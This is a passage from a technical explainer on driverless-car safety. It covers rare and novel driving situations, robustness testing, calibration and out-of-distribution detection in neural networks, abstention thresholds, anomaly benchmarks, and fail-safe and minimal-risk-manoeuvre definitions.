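Koopman adds that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by a driverless car is by definition an edge case, something it was under-trained on. This seems too broad. The traffic-sign detector that Hodge and colleagues describe had seen one of the European signs it misread, and the developers' tuning caused the mistake. More examples might have helped, but if we call every mistake an edge case, we can't ask whether novelty caused a particular one.

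A rare kind of event can be novel to a car simply because it happens to be missing from the car's driving data. Something that happens once every 100 million miles has a 90% chance (e<sup>−0.1</sup>) of not occurring in 10 million miles of driving. If it is missing, the car has no more experience of it than of a situation that has never happened.

### Two worlds with the same failure rate

How much this matters depends on how many kinds of rare case there are. Koopman's slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles, so they see about 1,000 surprises.

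In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all, leaving hardly any danger.

In the other world there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The 1,000 surprises are nearly all of different kinds, so they cover about 1% of the total. If the developers fix every one perfectly, the other 99% remain, and the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

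A reliability test before the repairs would have given the same result in both worlds, but developers gain much more from finding and fixing faults in the world with 100 kinds of surprise. If they permanently fix each kind the first time it appears, halving the rate of surprises there takes about 69 million miles, or about four months for the fleet of 4,000 taxis considered earlier. The same fleet would need about 69 billion miles, or 316 years, in the world with 100,000 kinds.

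Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its rare kinds, each negligible alone, add up to a large share of the total. It is an empirical question whether real roads are like this, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in a slide title. Real roads surely present a mixture of a few surprises that recur often and a great many that don't. Repairs would then bring quick progress until the recurring problems are gone, and much slower progress after that. Early improvement in a fleet's record would therefore be weak evidence of how much further it will improve.

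The arithmetic also depends on repairs working. In a later article, Koopman warns that retraining on a known edge case sometimes fails to fix it, and speculates that this is a particular problem for cars that use a single large network from camera to steering, where it can be hard to work out which new examples would correct a faulty behavior.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a 2024 comment in *Nature Communications*, Liu and Feng argue that the difficulty comes from rarity itself, combined with the huge number of variables in a driving scene, and not from the shape of the tail. Their argument concerns learning. At each step of training, a program estimates from a batch of examples which way to adjust the network's parameters. If only one example in a million carries information about danger, the random effects of the others swamp it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove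 that the variance of the estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the program ignored the ordinary examples.

In general, the factor is 10<sup>r</sup>, where 10<sup>-r</sup> is the share of critical examples. The proof assumes that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the adjustment on average, an assumption Liu and Feng acknowledge they make mainly to simplify the theory. They also report that common driving examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

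This is a problem even where there are only 100 kinds of surprise, because ten examples of each may be too few for the network to learn from. The shape of the tail still matters, because it determines how many kinds of surprise developers have no example of. Danger is equally rare overall in Koopman's two worlds, but a billion miles of testing nearly solves the problem in one and achieves almost nothing in the other.

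### Estimating what has not turned up yet

Developers can't count the kinds of surprise they have never seen. They can, however, estimate how often the next surprise will be of an unseen kind, using a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a record contains *N* surprises, and N<sub>1</sub> kinds appear in it exactly once, then

probability that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ N<sub>1</sub>/N

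If we remove one surprise from the record at random, the chance that it was the only one of its kind is N<sub>1</sub>/N. In that case, the rest of the record contains nothing like it. The next surprise on the road compares to the full record in nearly the same way as the removed surprise compares to the rest, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about N<sub>1</sub>/N.

Suppose a fleet has logged 200 surprises in 200 million miles. Thirty kinds turned up repeatedly and account for 160 of them, and 40 kinds turned up once each. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 40/200, or 20%. At one surprise per million miles, a new kind should appear about once every 5 million miles.

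Koopman's two worlds would give clearly different estimates fairly early. After 100 million miles and 100 surprises, about 37 kinds would have appeared exactly once in the world with 100 kinds, so the estimate would be 37%. In the world with 100,000 kinds, almost every surprise would be a different kind, so the estimate would be nearly 100%. After a billion miles, the estimate would be almost zero in the first world and 99% in the second.

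The estimate is weak because it depends on how surprises are sorted into kinds. If 25 of the fleet's 40 one-off surprises were different arrangements of roadworks, an engineer could file them all under "roadworks". N<sub>1</sub> would drop to 15 and the estimate to 7.5%, although the car would be no safer. Two surprises should count as the same kind only if the same repair fixes both. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed lanes in 2026, before and after a software update, suggests that it may be difficult to judge whether a repair fixes both.

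The formula also assumes that the next surprise comes from the same profile as the earlier ones, and that someone noticed them all. It doesn't predict what a new surprise will look like or how bad it will be. The fleet above can still be compared with the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At one new kind of surprise per 5 million miles, deaths from new kinds alone would exceed that rate if more than about one in 18 of them killed somebody.

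ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, uses the same distinction between seen and unseen. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The system handles it, and tests show this | Developers know that it is hazardous |
| **Unknown** | The system would handle it, though nobody has checked | The system would behave dangerously, and nobody knows |

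Developers begin with many unsafe scenarios, some known and some unknown, and try to reduce both groups. They make known unsafe scenarios safe by changing the design or restricting where the system may operate. They use analysis, simulation and road tests to discover the unknown ones. Release is justified once the evidence indicates that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

Rare inputs belong in the top row and novel inputs in the bottom row. Good and Turing's formula helps with the unknown unsafe area because it estimates how often scenarios from that area will occur, though it can't identify them. In the world with 100,000 kinds, exploration would barely reduce that area, and the developers would have to make the system safe some other way.

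One such way is to build a system that deals acceptably with scenarios nobody has explored, which enlarges the unknown *safe* area. A car that slows down for any unexplained object on the road handles a fallen wardrobe even if its developers never considered one. Robustness in the NIST and ISO/IEC sense would achieve this, but it is difficult to demonstrate because the scenarios are unknown.

### Stress testing with bad data

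Robustness tests originally checked how software reacted to invalid inputs, following the IEEE definition. Ballista, an early project at Carnegie Mellon University, kept a dictionary of troublesome values, such as the largest possible integer, and fed them to the functions of 30 software systems, including versions of Windows from 95 to XP. Most of the systems mishandled more than 10% of the tests. In 57 cases, a single call with bad values crashed the entire operating system.

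Robots needed a different method. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, a 2018 paper by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues from the same university, describes five years of tests on 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries. A robot usually has to start up, exchange messages between its parts and respond to its own sensors before it does anything worth testing, so a tester learns very little by sending it one bad value before it is running. Their tool let the robot run normally and altered individual messages on its internal network. Typically, it set one field to a bad value in every message of a certain type between two chosen times.

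The tool also checked for unsafe behaviour. Testers wrote rules that the robot must never break, for example that it stays still while the emergency stop is on, and a separate monitor compared the robot's behaviour with these rules. On one robot with a written safety specification, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without making the software crash or freeze.

Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of them, and another 22% needed several bad fields in one message. Only 12 bugs required bad data more than once. But the team could tell for 133 bugs whether normal messages also had to come before or after the bad one. They did for 74 of these, which supports the decision to test robots while they run.

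A small bug can make a system unsafe when it receives an unexpected value. One robot was programmed to slow down if its speed was above a limit. Software sometimes produces the value NaN ("not a number") when a calculation has no meaningful result, and checking whether NaN is greater than a number always gives false. When the speed reading became NaN, the check therefore never triggered, and the robot kept accelerating. Another vehicle's speed limit worked only when it drove forwards, because reversing gave a negative speed, which is always below a positive limit.

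Simple checks on incoming data would have prevented most of these bugs. Rejecting impossible values would have stopped 58, and checking that related values were consistent would have stopped another 40. Only 14 could not have been prevented this way. The systems were mostly prototypes, so finished products may do better.

It is much less informative about the cones, because every pixel of that scene would have passed the checks. Perception networks need to be tested on inputs that are valid but difficult, so testers add blur, haze, noise or lighting changes to ordinary images. In experiments Koopman summarised in 2018, defocus and haze caused significant problems for the network being tested.

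The ISO/IEC draft turns this practice into a procedure. Developers list the disturbances they expect by breaking the intended domain down into factors such as weather, lighting and road condition, and they set a threshold for each disturbance. They measure how far performance drops under each disturbance separately and under meaningful combinations, using test data as independent of the training data as they can reasonably make it. After release, they repeat the measurements on fresh data and add disturbances that turn up in the field. The procedure should catch a network that fails in haze, but it won't test for a disturbance that nobody has listed and that hasn't yet occurred in the field.

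### Searching for rare failures

Testers can also have a computer search for situations in which the system fails. In the DeepMind paper *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that testing a learned system on randomly drawn situations can miss its failures entirely and lead developers to release something unsafe. Their method searches for failures deliberately. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built a simulator that could test a complete driving system, including its neural networks, with the same kind of weighted oversampling that DNV later used.

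Another technique, splitting, reaches a rare event in stages. Suppose a simulated car hits the vehicle ahead in one of every million encounters. Random simulation would need several million runs to produce a few crashes. With splitting, testers first measure how often the gap falls below ten metres, say in one run in 100. They restart many copies from those moments and find that the gap falls below two metres in one of 100, then restart from there and find that one in 100 ends in a crash. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million, and each stage needs only a few thousand runs. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of their comment, caution that choosing good stages is difficult for complex problems.

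The search for failures also has to continue as the software changes. *Efficient Black box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that testing each update on the same fixed scenarios leads to overfitting and false confidence. Developers fix the failures found in those scenarios and the score rises, but the scenarios miss the failures that the update introduced.

More recent work has tried to make the same basic approach more efficient. DNV's 2026 method is an example, but full city traffic is much harder than the simulated cruise control and drone in its trials. In 2024 Liu and Feng wrote that many existing methods could handle only short scenes with a few moving objects, because the weighted estimates vary wildly as scenes get more complex. One remedy from their group trains the simulated traffic only on safety-critical moments, so that the other vehicles learn to create dangerous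 situations without training on thousands of uneventful miles.

All of these methods search a space that somebody has defined. Koopman says in his slides that simulation and closed test tracks each "only tests things you have thought of". That is a little unfair to the search methods, which can combine familiar elements in ways no engineer considered, and new combinations are a large part of the problem. A simulator that includes hand-held signs, fixed signs and pedestrians might well produce the confusing road worker without anybody specifying that case. But if its designers left out hand-held signs, no search will find the failure.

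A search that finds 50 new ways to crash the car gives its developers 50 useful things to fix, but unlike road testing, it doesn't directly measure a failure rate. To estimate that rate, they need the probability of each situation in real traffic, which is largely a guess if the situation has only ever occurred in a simulator.

### Whether robustness is only reliability over a wider profile

Someone could reasonably object that robustness doesn't need to be a separate concept. If snow is a concern, engineers can add it to the profile with its proper weight and recompute the reliability. The delivery robots seem to support this objection, since the choice between them depended on the number of snowy days.

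One of the ISO/IEC draft's examples of a robustness concern supports the objection. A speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women ends up with users who are 80% male. If it recognises 90% of what men say and 98% of what women say, its overall accuracy falls from 94% to 91.6%. Anyone who knew the accuracy for each group could have predicted this by reweighting the average for the new mix of users.

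The objection holds even with a heavy tail, up to a point. In Koopman's example, with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of random driving contains about 1,000 surprises, enough to measure the overall rate to within about 6%. Testers don't have to list the kinds or know their probabilities. Random driving samples each kind in proportion to how often it occurs, so the measured failure rate estimates the rate for all kinds, including those that haven't turned up yet.

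Reweighting stops working when the new profile is unknown. Test driving samples conditions only as they were during the test. Afterwards, a city may license a new type of scooter, or a road agency may change how it closes lanes. These cases had zero probability in the old profile, and in the new one both their probability and the system's score on them are unknown. Assessors can assume values for both, but the reweighted average then depends almost entirely on those assumptions.

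Time is also a problem, because even in an unchanging world, few developers can drive far enough before release to put a useful upper limit on the rate of deaths. In the meantime, they can test robustness, for instance by removing every example of snow from the training data and then testing the car in simulated snow. This gives some indication of how the car handles new conditions, though snow may be easier to handle than the new conditions it meets after release.

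Several standards classify robustness under reliability. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, makes it a sub-characteristic of reliability, and ISO 25010, the general model for software, does the same for fault tolerance. Avižienis and colleagues instead treat robustness and reliability as aspects of dependability. The classification does little harm if manufacturers report the two results separately. A single combined figure would favour robot A in any city with fewer than nine days of snow and would not show what happens when it snows.

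*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 post accompanying a position paper, argues that if surprises have a heavy tail, repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures may never make it acceptably safe. The car would also have to cope with situations nobody foresaw and detect when it is in one.

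## Whether a system can tell that an input is new to it

A car can respond cautiously to a situation nobody foresaw only if its software detects that the situation is new. A neural network's confidence in its answers is an unreliable sign of this, because it can be very high even for an object unlike anything in the training data. A car that slowed down only when confidence was low could therefore fail to slow down for a new object.

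### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer computes a raw score *z* for every class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

confidence in class *k* = e<sup>z<sub>k</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>z<sub>K</sub></sup>)

The percentages always add up to 100% over the *K* classes on the list, which leaves no share for "none of these". Suppose a classifier with three classes meets an ordinary van, and later a wardrobe that has fallen off a lorry:

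| | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Traffic cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van: raw score | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Van: confidence | 0.7% | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| Wardrobe: raw score | −9 | −4 | −10 |
| Wardrobe: confidence | 0.7% | 99.1% | 0.2% |

The wardrobe's raw scores are all far below the van's, which could have been a warning. Softmax discards this information because its percentages depend only on the differences between scores, and "vehicle" leads the other classes by five and six points in both cases.

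Checking the raw scores instead helps only if the wardrobe gets low ones. Training pushes the scores towards the right answers on the training examples but barely constrains them on other inputs, so the wardrobe could just as easily have scored 3, 8 and 2, the same as the van. Scores can also grow with distance from the training data, because the last layer multiplies a list of features by fixed weights. If an input has the same features as the van but twice as strong, its scores double to 6, 16 and 4 (ignoring any constant terms), and the confidence rises to 99.995%.

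Training also rewards high confidence directly. The usual penalty for each example is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the network's confidence in the right class. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% on an example the network already gets right cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a large network that classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its penalty by becoming more confident.

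### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. If a network is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort *n* answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps:

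ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub>/n) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|

Here n<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in bin *m*. Suppose 1,000 answers fall into two bins. The first has 600 answers, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%. The second has 400 answers, with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%.

Guo and colleagues found that larger, more accurate networks were often worse calibrated. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for an older five-layer design. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data, cut the larger network's ECE to 1.26%. It makes the percentages less extreme without changing which class comes first.

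Temperature scaling would not help with the wardrobe, because dividing the scores by 2 lowers the van's confidence from 99.1% to 88% and the wardrobe's to the same figure.

To decide when to stop, a car needs confidence scores that rank successes above failures, a property called discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

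Good calibration does not imply good discrimination. A pedestrian detector that is right in 9,500 of 10,000 decisions and reports 95% confidence every time has zero calibration error, but its discrimination is 0.5. A rule to stop the car below 90% confidence would catch none of the 500 mistakes, and a rule to stop below 96% would stop it at all 10,000 decisions. A detector that reports 52% when it is right and 51% when it is wrong is poorly calibrated, but a rule to stop below 52% would catch every mistake with no unnecessary stops.

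Both measures describe only the data used to test the system, and good results on familiar data may not carry over to new data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion increased, whichever method they used to estimate confidence. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted pictures but lost much of its benefit with stronger distortion. On advertising data, it gave worse probabilities under shifted conditions than the uncorrected network did.

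They also showed images containing no digits to networks trained on handwritten digits. Most methods still produced high-confidence answers, or in their words were "confidently wrong".

### Ensembles, distance and reconstruction

*Ensembles* did best overall in Ovadia and colleagues' tests. Developers train several copies of a network from different random starting points, run them all on the same input and average their percentages. Training pushes the copies to agree on inputs similar to the training examples, but much less so on other inputs. If three of five copies call the wardrobe a vehicle with 99% confidence, while one calls it a pedestrian and one a cone, the average confidence in "vehicle" is only about 60%. Five copies provided most of the benefit in the tests, but a car then has to run five networks instead of one.

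But the copies are trained on the same data, so they can have the same gaps and make the same confident mistake, much like the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

*Distance-based* methods skip the stated confidence and measure how far an input lies from the training data. Distances between raw pixels mean little, since moving a van slightly to the left changes thousands of them. The method therefore measures distance between features that a network extracts from the image. PixOOD, a recent example that de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, works as follows:

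1. A large pretrained vision network cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, so that similar patches get similar lists.
2. During training, the method groups the patches of each known class, such as road or building, around 1,000 typical examples called prototypes.
3. On the road, it measures the distance from each new patch to the nearest prototype of every class, and also computes the patch's ordinary class score.
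4. It compares these two numbers with their usual spread for each class, and flags the patch if it is untypical of all of them.

The result depends heavily on the first step. If the vision network gives a new object nearly the same list of numbers as ordinary tarmac, the distance between the two lists will be small and the system will treat the object as road.

In methods based on *reconstruction error*, a network tries to rebuild the input from a simplified description, and a large mismatch suggests that the input is new. For example, the network might redraw a street scene from the labels that the car's perception software assigned. If the software labelled a wardrobe as road, the redrawn scene shows tarmac where the camera image shows a wardrobe. According to de Martino and colleagues, complex or repetitive textures also tend to cause mismatches, and therefore false alarms.

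### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

All of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system treats an input as new. *Conformal prediction* is a way to choose that threshold with a mathematical guarantee.

Developers compute the novelty score for *n* familiar inputs that they kept out of training, choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee for the next input is then

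P(score ≤ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the next input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and exceeding the threshold. This holds regardless of how the network works or how the scores are distributed. A classifier can use the same method to output a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least 95% of the time.

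The argument does need *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. A novel input violates this by definition, because none of the calibration inputs came from its source. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on familiar inputs but sets no minimum on how many novel inputs the detector will catch. If the output is a set of possible labels, it can't include the right one for the wardrobe, because that label isn't on the classifier's list.

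The 5% is also an average over all familiar inputs. If 5% of a car's driving is at night, the detector could raise a false alarm on every night-time input and none during the day, and still satisfy the guarantee.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the mismatch between calibration and use for robot arms that follow written instructions. An existing method, SAFE, trains a small network to estimate from the robot controller's internal state whether the current attempt will fail, and sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful attempts. Their paper, *SAFECAST*, added attempts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both the training and calibration data.

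The researchers scored the alarms by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures that triggered an alarm. On a real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one controller and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. But an alarm that went off on every attempt would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, because around six in ten attempts failed, so neither version beat a permanent alarm with the first controller. A permanent alarm is useless, which makes F1 a poor measure here, but the comparison also suggests that the detectors missed many failures. The extra data improved the results by making the calibration attempts more like real use, at least for the kinds of change that the researchers had thought of.

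### Setting the threshold for stopping

Abstention means declining to act or answer, or handing the case over, when confidence is too low. A simple rule for a car is to stop whenever the novelty score exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, the car makes fewer needless stops but misses more novel inputs.

Suppose that scores for familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for novel inputs follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 3. This is a good detector, with a discrimination of 0.98 between familiar and novel inputs. The car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour:

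| Threshold | False alarms per decision | False alarms per hour | Novel inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 1,800 | 9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 360 | 25% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 36 | 54% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 0.36 | 90% |
| 5.00 | 0.00003% | 0.01 | 98% |

A 1% false-alarm rate interrupts the car every ten seconds on average. If the operator reduces this to about one needless stop per 100 hours, the detector will miss 98% of novel inputs on any single decision.

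Genuinely new inputs are so rare that nearly every alarm is false. The hypothetical fleet in the section on robustness met a new kind of surprise about once every 5 million miles, or 200,000 hours at 25 mph. A detector that checked ten inputs a second with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 72 million false alarms for each new kind of surprise.

A wardrobe stays in view for many decisions in a row, so the car could wait for three consecutive alarms before stopping. This would delay its response by a fifth of a second, or about five metres at 60 mph. It would also reduce false alarms, from 360 an hour to about one every 28 hours if they were independent. The real reduction would be much smaller, because successive camera images are nearly identical and an odd shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next few as well. Developers would have to measure the reduction on continuous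 driving rather than on separate images.

The best threshold also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that going on would cause harm, stopping is worthwhile when

p > cost of a needless stop / (cost of a needless stop + cost of the harm)

If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever *p* exceeds about 0.01%. This rule requires *p* to be well calibrated, down to hundredths of a percent, but calibration tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Developers can calculate the right threshold for familiar hazards but have to guess it for new ones.

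### What recent benchmarks show

Objects lying on the road are a natural test for these methods. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, cite estimates that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014. They recorded 70 drives past objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards, nearly all of which they had placed on the road themselves. They checked that none of the objects appeared in the training data. The car carried a LiDAR, which measures distances by laser, and a few dozen of the about 100,000 points in a typical scan belong to the strange object.

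They kept 51 of the drives as a hidden test set. The table shows results on it for three simple methods and a newer one from Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Average precision is the share of flagged points that belong to strange objects, averaged over thresholds. The next column gives the share of ordinary points that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the strange ones. A method finds an object if the outline it predicts overlaps the true one by at least half. The last column is calculated from the published object scores.

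| Method | Average precision | Ordinary points flagged | Objects found | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw score | 0.95% | 81.49% | 26.14% | about 2,300 |
| Extra "unknown" class | 3.92% | 78.60% | 17.64% | about 310 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 5.17% | 58.05% | 16.75% | about 200 |
| Li and colleagues | 61.31% | 3.30% | 25.58% | about 38 |

The large improvement within a year comes almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The newest method still finds only about a quarter of the objects, roughly the same share as the crudest method. The overlap requirement makes this result look worse than it is, because a car that detects only a third of a mattress can still brake for it.

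Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when there are so many ordinary points. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) combined LiDAR with eight cameras and tested the method on the 19 drives that Nekrasov and colleagues had released for development. These drives contain 193.9 million points, of which 87,499 belong to strange objects. In catching 95% of those, the method also flagged 20.55 million ordinary points, so only about one flagged point in 250 belonged to a strange object. Li and colleagues' method, which the ReinSeg comparison leaves out, flagged 1.43% of the ordinary points on the same drives. The same calculation gives about one correct flag in 34. Grouping neighbouring points into objects removes many of the stray false alarms.

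Results on camera images look much better, partly because the usual benchmarks count only pixels on the road surface. de Martino and colleagues tested a small version of PixOOD on 1,203 street images. On road pixels alone, its average precision was 87.46%, and it flagged 1.81% of ordinary pixels when catching 95% of anomalous pixels. Over the whole image, average precision fell to 0.20% and the share of ordinary pixels flagged rose to 70.49%. A car can ignore most alarms from the sky and buildings, but only if its software has correctly identified where the road is.

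They also tested the method on 1,800 railway images with artificial obstacles. They aimed for 25 images a second, since a detector on a vehicle has to keep up with the camera. After they rewrote part of the software, it processed 75 images a second on a small onboard computer, up from about four. It reached that speed at reduced resolution, where average precision was 39.51%. The best average precision, 56.75%, came from a different version at much higher resolution.

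High scores can also hide weaknesses on particular kinds of object. *LARAD* (2026) reports an average precision of 96.59% on a 100-image part of the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) benchmark, where the strange objects include animals and unusual vehicles. But the method, which relies on how objects fit into the layout of the scene, is weaker on very small, isolated obstacles.

### Whether detection needs assumptions about novelty

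The uneven results illustrate the general objection that no detector can work for every kind of novelty without assumptions about what novelty looks like. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate accepts a region that contains 99% of familiar inputs, so it misses any novel input that falls inside that region. For a given false-alarm rate, the best detector flags the inputs with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the probability of input *x* among familiar inputs and q(x) is its probability among novel ones. Developers can estimate p(x) from data, but they have no data for q(x) and have to assume something about it. *OoDIS* (2024), another road benchmark, makes the same point that nobody can know in advance which anomalies a system will meet.

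A detector that looks for unusual values can miss a fault that produces ordinary ones. If a speed sensor jams and reports the fleet's average speed forever, such a detector would never flag it, although one that looks for normal variation over time would flag it quickly. Hodge and colleagues mention software that expects a temperature in Celsius and receives it in Fahrenheit. A cool day of 5°C then arrives as 41, which is a plausible Celsius temperature for a very hot day.

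Experiments support the objection too. Many methods learn from stand-ins for novel inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, pastes everyday objects into street scenes at random. Li and colleagues compared two kinds of stand-in on the development drives. Average precision was 2.09% with unlabelled objects already in the recordings, mostly things like bins, parking meters and lamps, and 67.10% with artificial bumps raised in the road surface. A combination that treated the unlabelled objects as uncertain examples reached 74.24%. The bumps presumably worked so well because the benchmark's strange objects also stick up out of the road, so they would be much less useful for detecting a strange hand signal.

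Engineers can reply that a detector need only catch the novelties that would cause a harmful action. In the LiDAR experiments, one network classified a chair on the road as a vehicle, and another classified an armchair as part of the road surface. A car would brake or steer around the chair but drive straight into the armchair, so a detector would only need to catch the second error.

Researchers already apply this reasoning to some extent. Nekrasov and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that may endanger the car and its passengers, and counting only road pixels has a similar effect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) goes further with Sentinel, a runtime monitor that looks for failing behaviour, whatever its cause, and needs no description of what the robot might encounter. One part checks whether the robot's planned actions stay consistent from moment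 to moment. The other gives video of the robot to a vision-language model, which judges whether the task is progressing.

The reply makes the problem easier because engineers can list harmful outcomes much more completely than they can list strange objects. Collisions and falls are on the list whatever the car or robot runs into. The reply still depends on an assumption about which actions are harmful in which situations. For solid obstacles, this assumption is simple. A car should not drive into anything that sticks up from the road, and it can check for such an obstacle without identifying it.

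Roadworks are harder. In the layout with diagonal cones, the path through the gap contains no obstacle, the cones and tarmac are familiar, and a car driving smoothly through the gap shows no sign of failing. Driving there is dangerous because the arrangement of the cones means that the lane is closed. A detector would have to recognise either that the arrangement is new or that the lane is closed, and the perception software has just failed to recognise the closure.

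## Graceful degradation: losing function without losing safety

Graceful degradation is a planned reduction in service that keeps a system safe after a fault or an input it cannot manage. For example, an autonomous car that detects a closed lane, a failed sensor or an object it cannot identify might slow down, leave the freeway at the next exit, or pull over and stop. Designers have to plan these responses in advance because nobody is monitoring the car who could improvise one.

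### What can follow a fault

Engineers describe responses to faults with a family of terms beginning with "fail-", but they use them inconsistently. To some, a "fail-operational" car keeps all of its functions after a fault. To others, it keeps just enough to reach a safe stop. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed this usage and proposed definitions based on four criteria:

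1. whether the system has a fault
2. whether it can stay in a safe state, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk
3. whether it still provides its specified function
4. whether it performs at least as well as a fault-free system should (its nominal performance)

A system with no fault is simply operational. For a given combination of faults *f*, the second and third criteria give a score o(f), and the fourth separates the two cases in which the system keeps working:

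| | Safe state | Function | Performance | o(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Continues | Nominal or better | 1 |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Continues | Below nominal | 1 |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Stops | None | 0 |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Either | Any | −1 |

Consider a car that steers electronically, with two motors turning the front wheels together. Motor A fails and produces no force. The correct term for the steering system then depends on motor B and on the rest of the vehicle:

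- If motor B can supply all the force the system is required to have, the steering is fail-operational and the car drives on as before.
- If motor B can supply only 60% of it, and this is enough to drive safely with gentler manoeuvres, the steering is fail-degraded.
- If motor B is too weak to steer with, but the vehicle is a slow shuttle on a straight private track, the steering can shut down while the brakes stop the shuttle. The steering is fail-safe.
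- If motor B is equally weak and the car is taking a bend at 60 mph, the steering is fail-unsafe.

Stolte and colleagues work through the first two cases, and the other two extend their example. Motor A itself is fail-safe in all four, because its designers made it go slack when it fails. If it jammed instead, motor B might not be able to overcome it.

A term such as "fail-operational" therefore describes how a system responds to particular faults, and it can be untrue of the whole system if the designers missed a single combination of faults. A system with 20 possible faults has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total. Car engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which leaves 20 cases to consider.

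The definitions also assume that the system's specification is complete. They were written for component failures, so they fit poorly when a car with working hardware meets an unfamiliar layout of cones. But the idea of a safe state still applies, and a driverless car needs one whether a component has failed or the layout is unfamiliar.

### The minimal risk condition and how a car reaches it

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that level 4 requires. It gets there by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. Under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of an international standard on these manoeuvres, a car begins one only as a last resort, when it cannot keep driving, and cannot then return to normal operation automatically. The car should stop as safely as it can, which may take longer than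 braking hard. It may break traffic rules in the process, for instance by stopping in a lane.

The standard sets requirements for the two simplest types. In a *straight stop* (type 1), the car brakes without steering, while in an *in-lane stop* (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems*, a British notice of the original proposal, listed three more types, in which the car stops in an adjacent lane, on the shoulder or in a parking lane. ISO has since started work on a second part of the standard about shoulder stops, which it now calls type 3.

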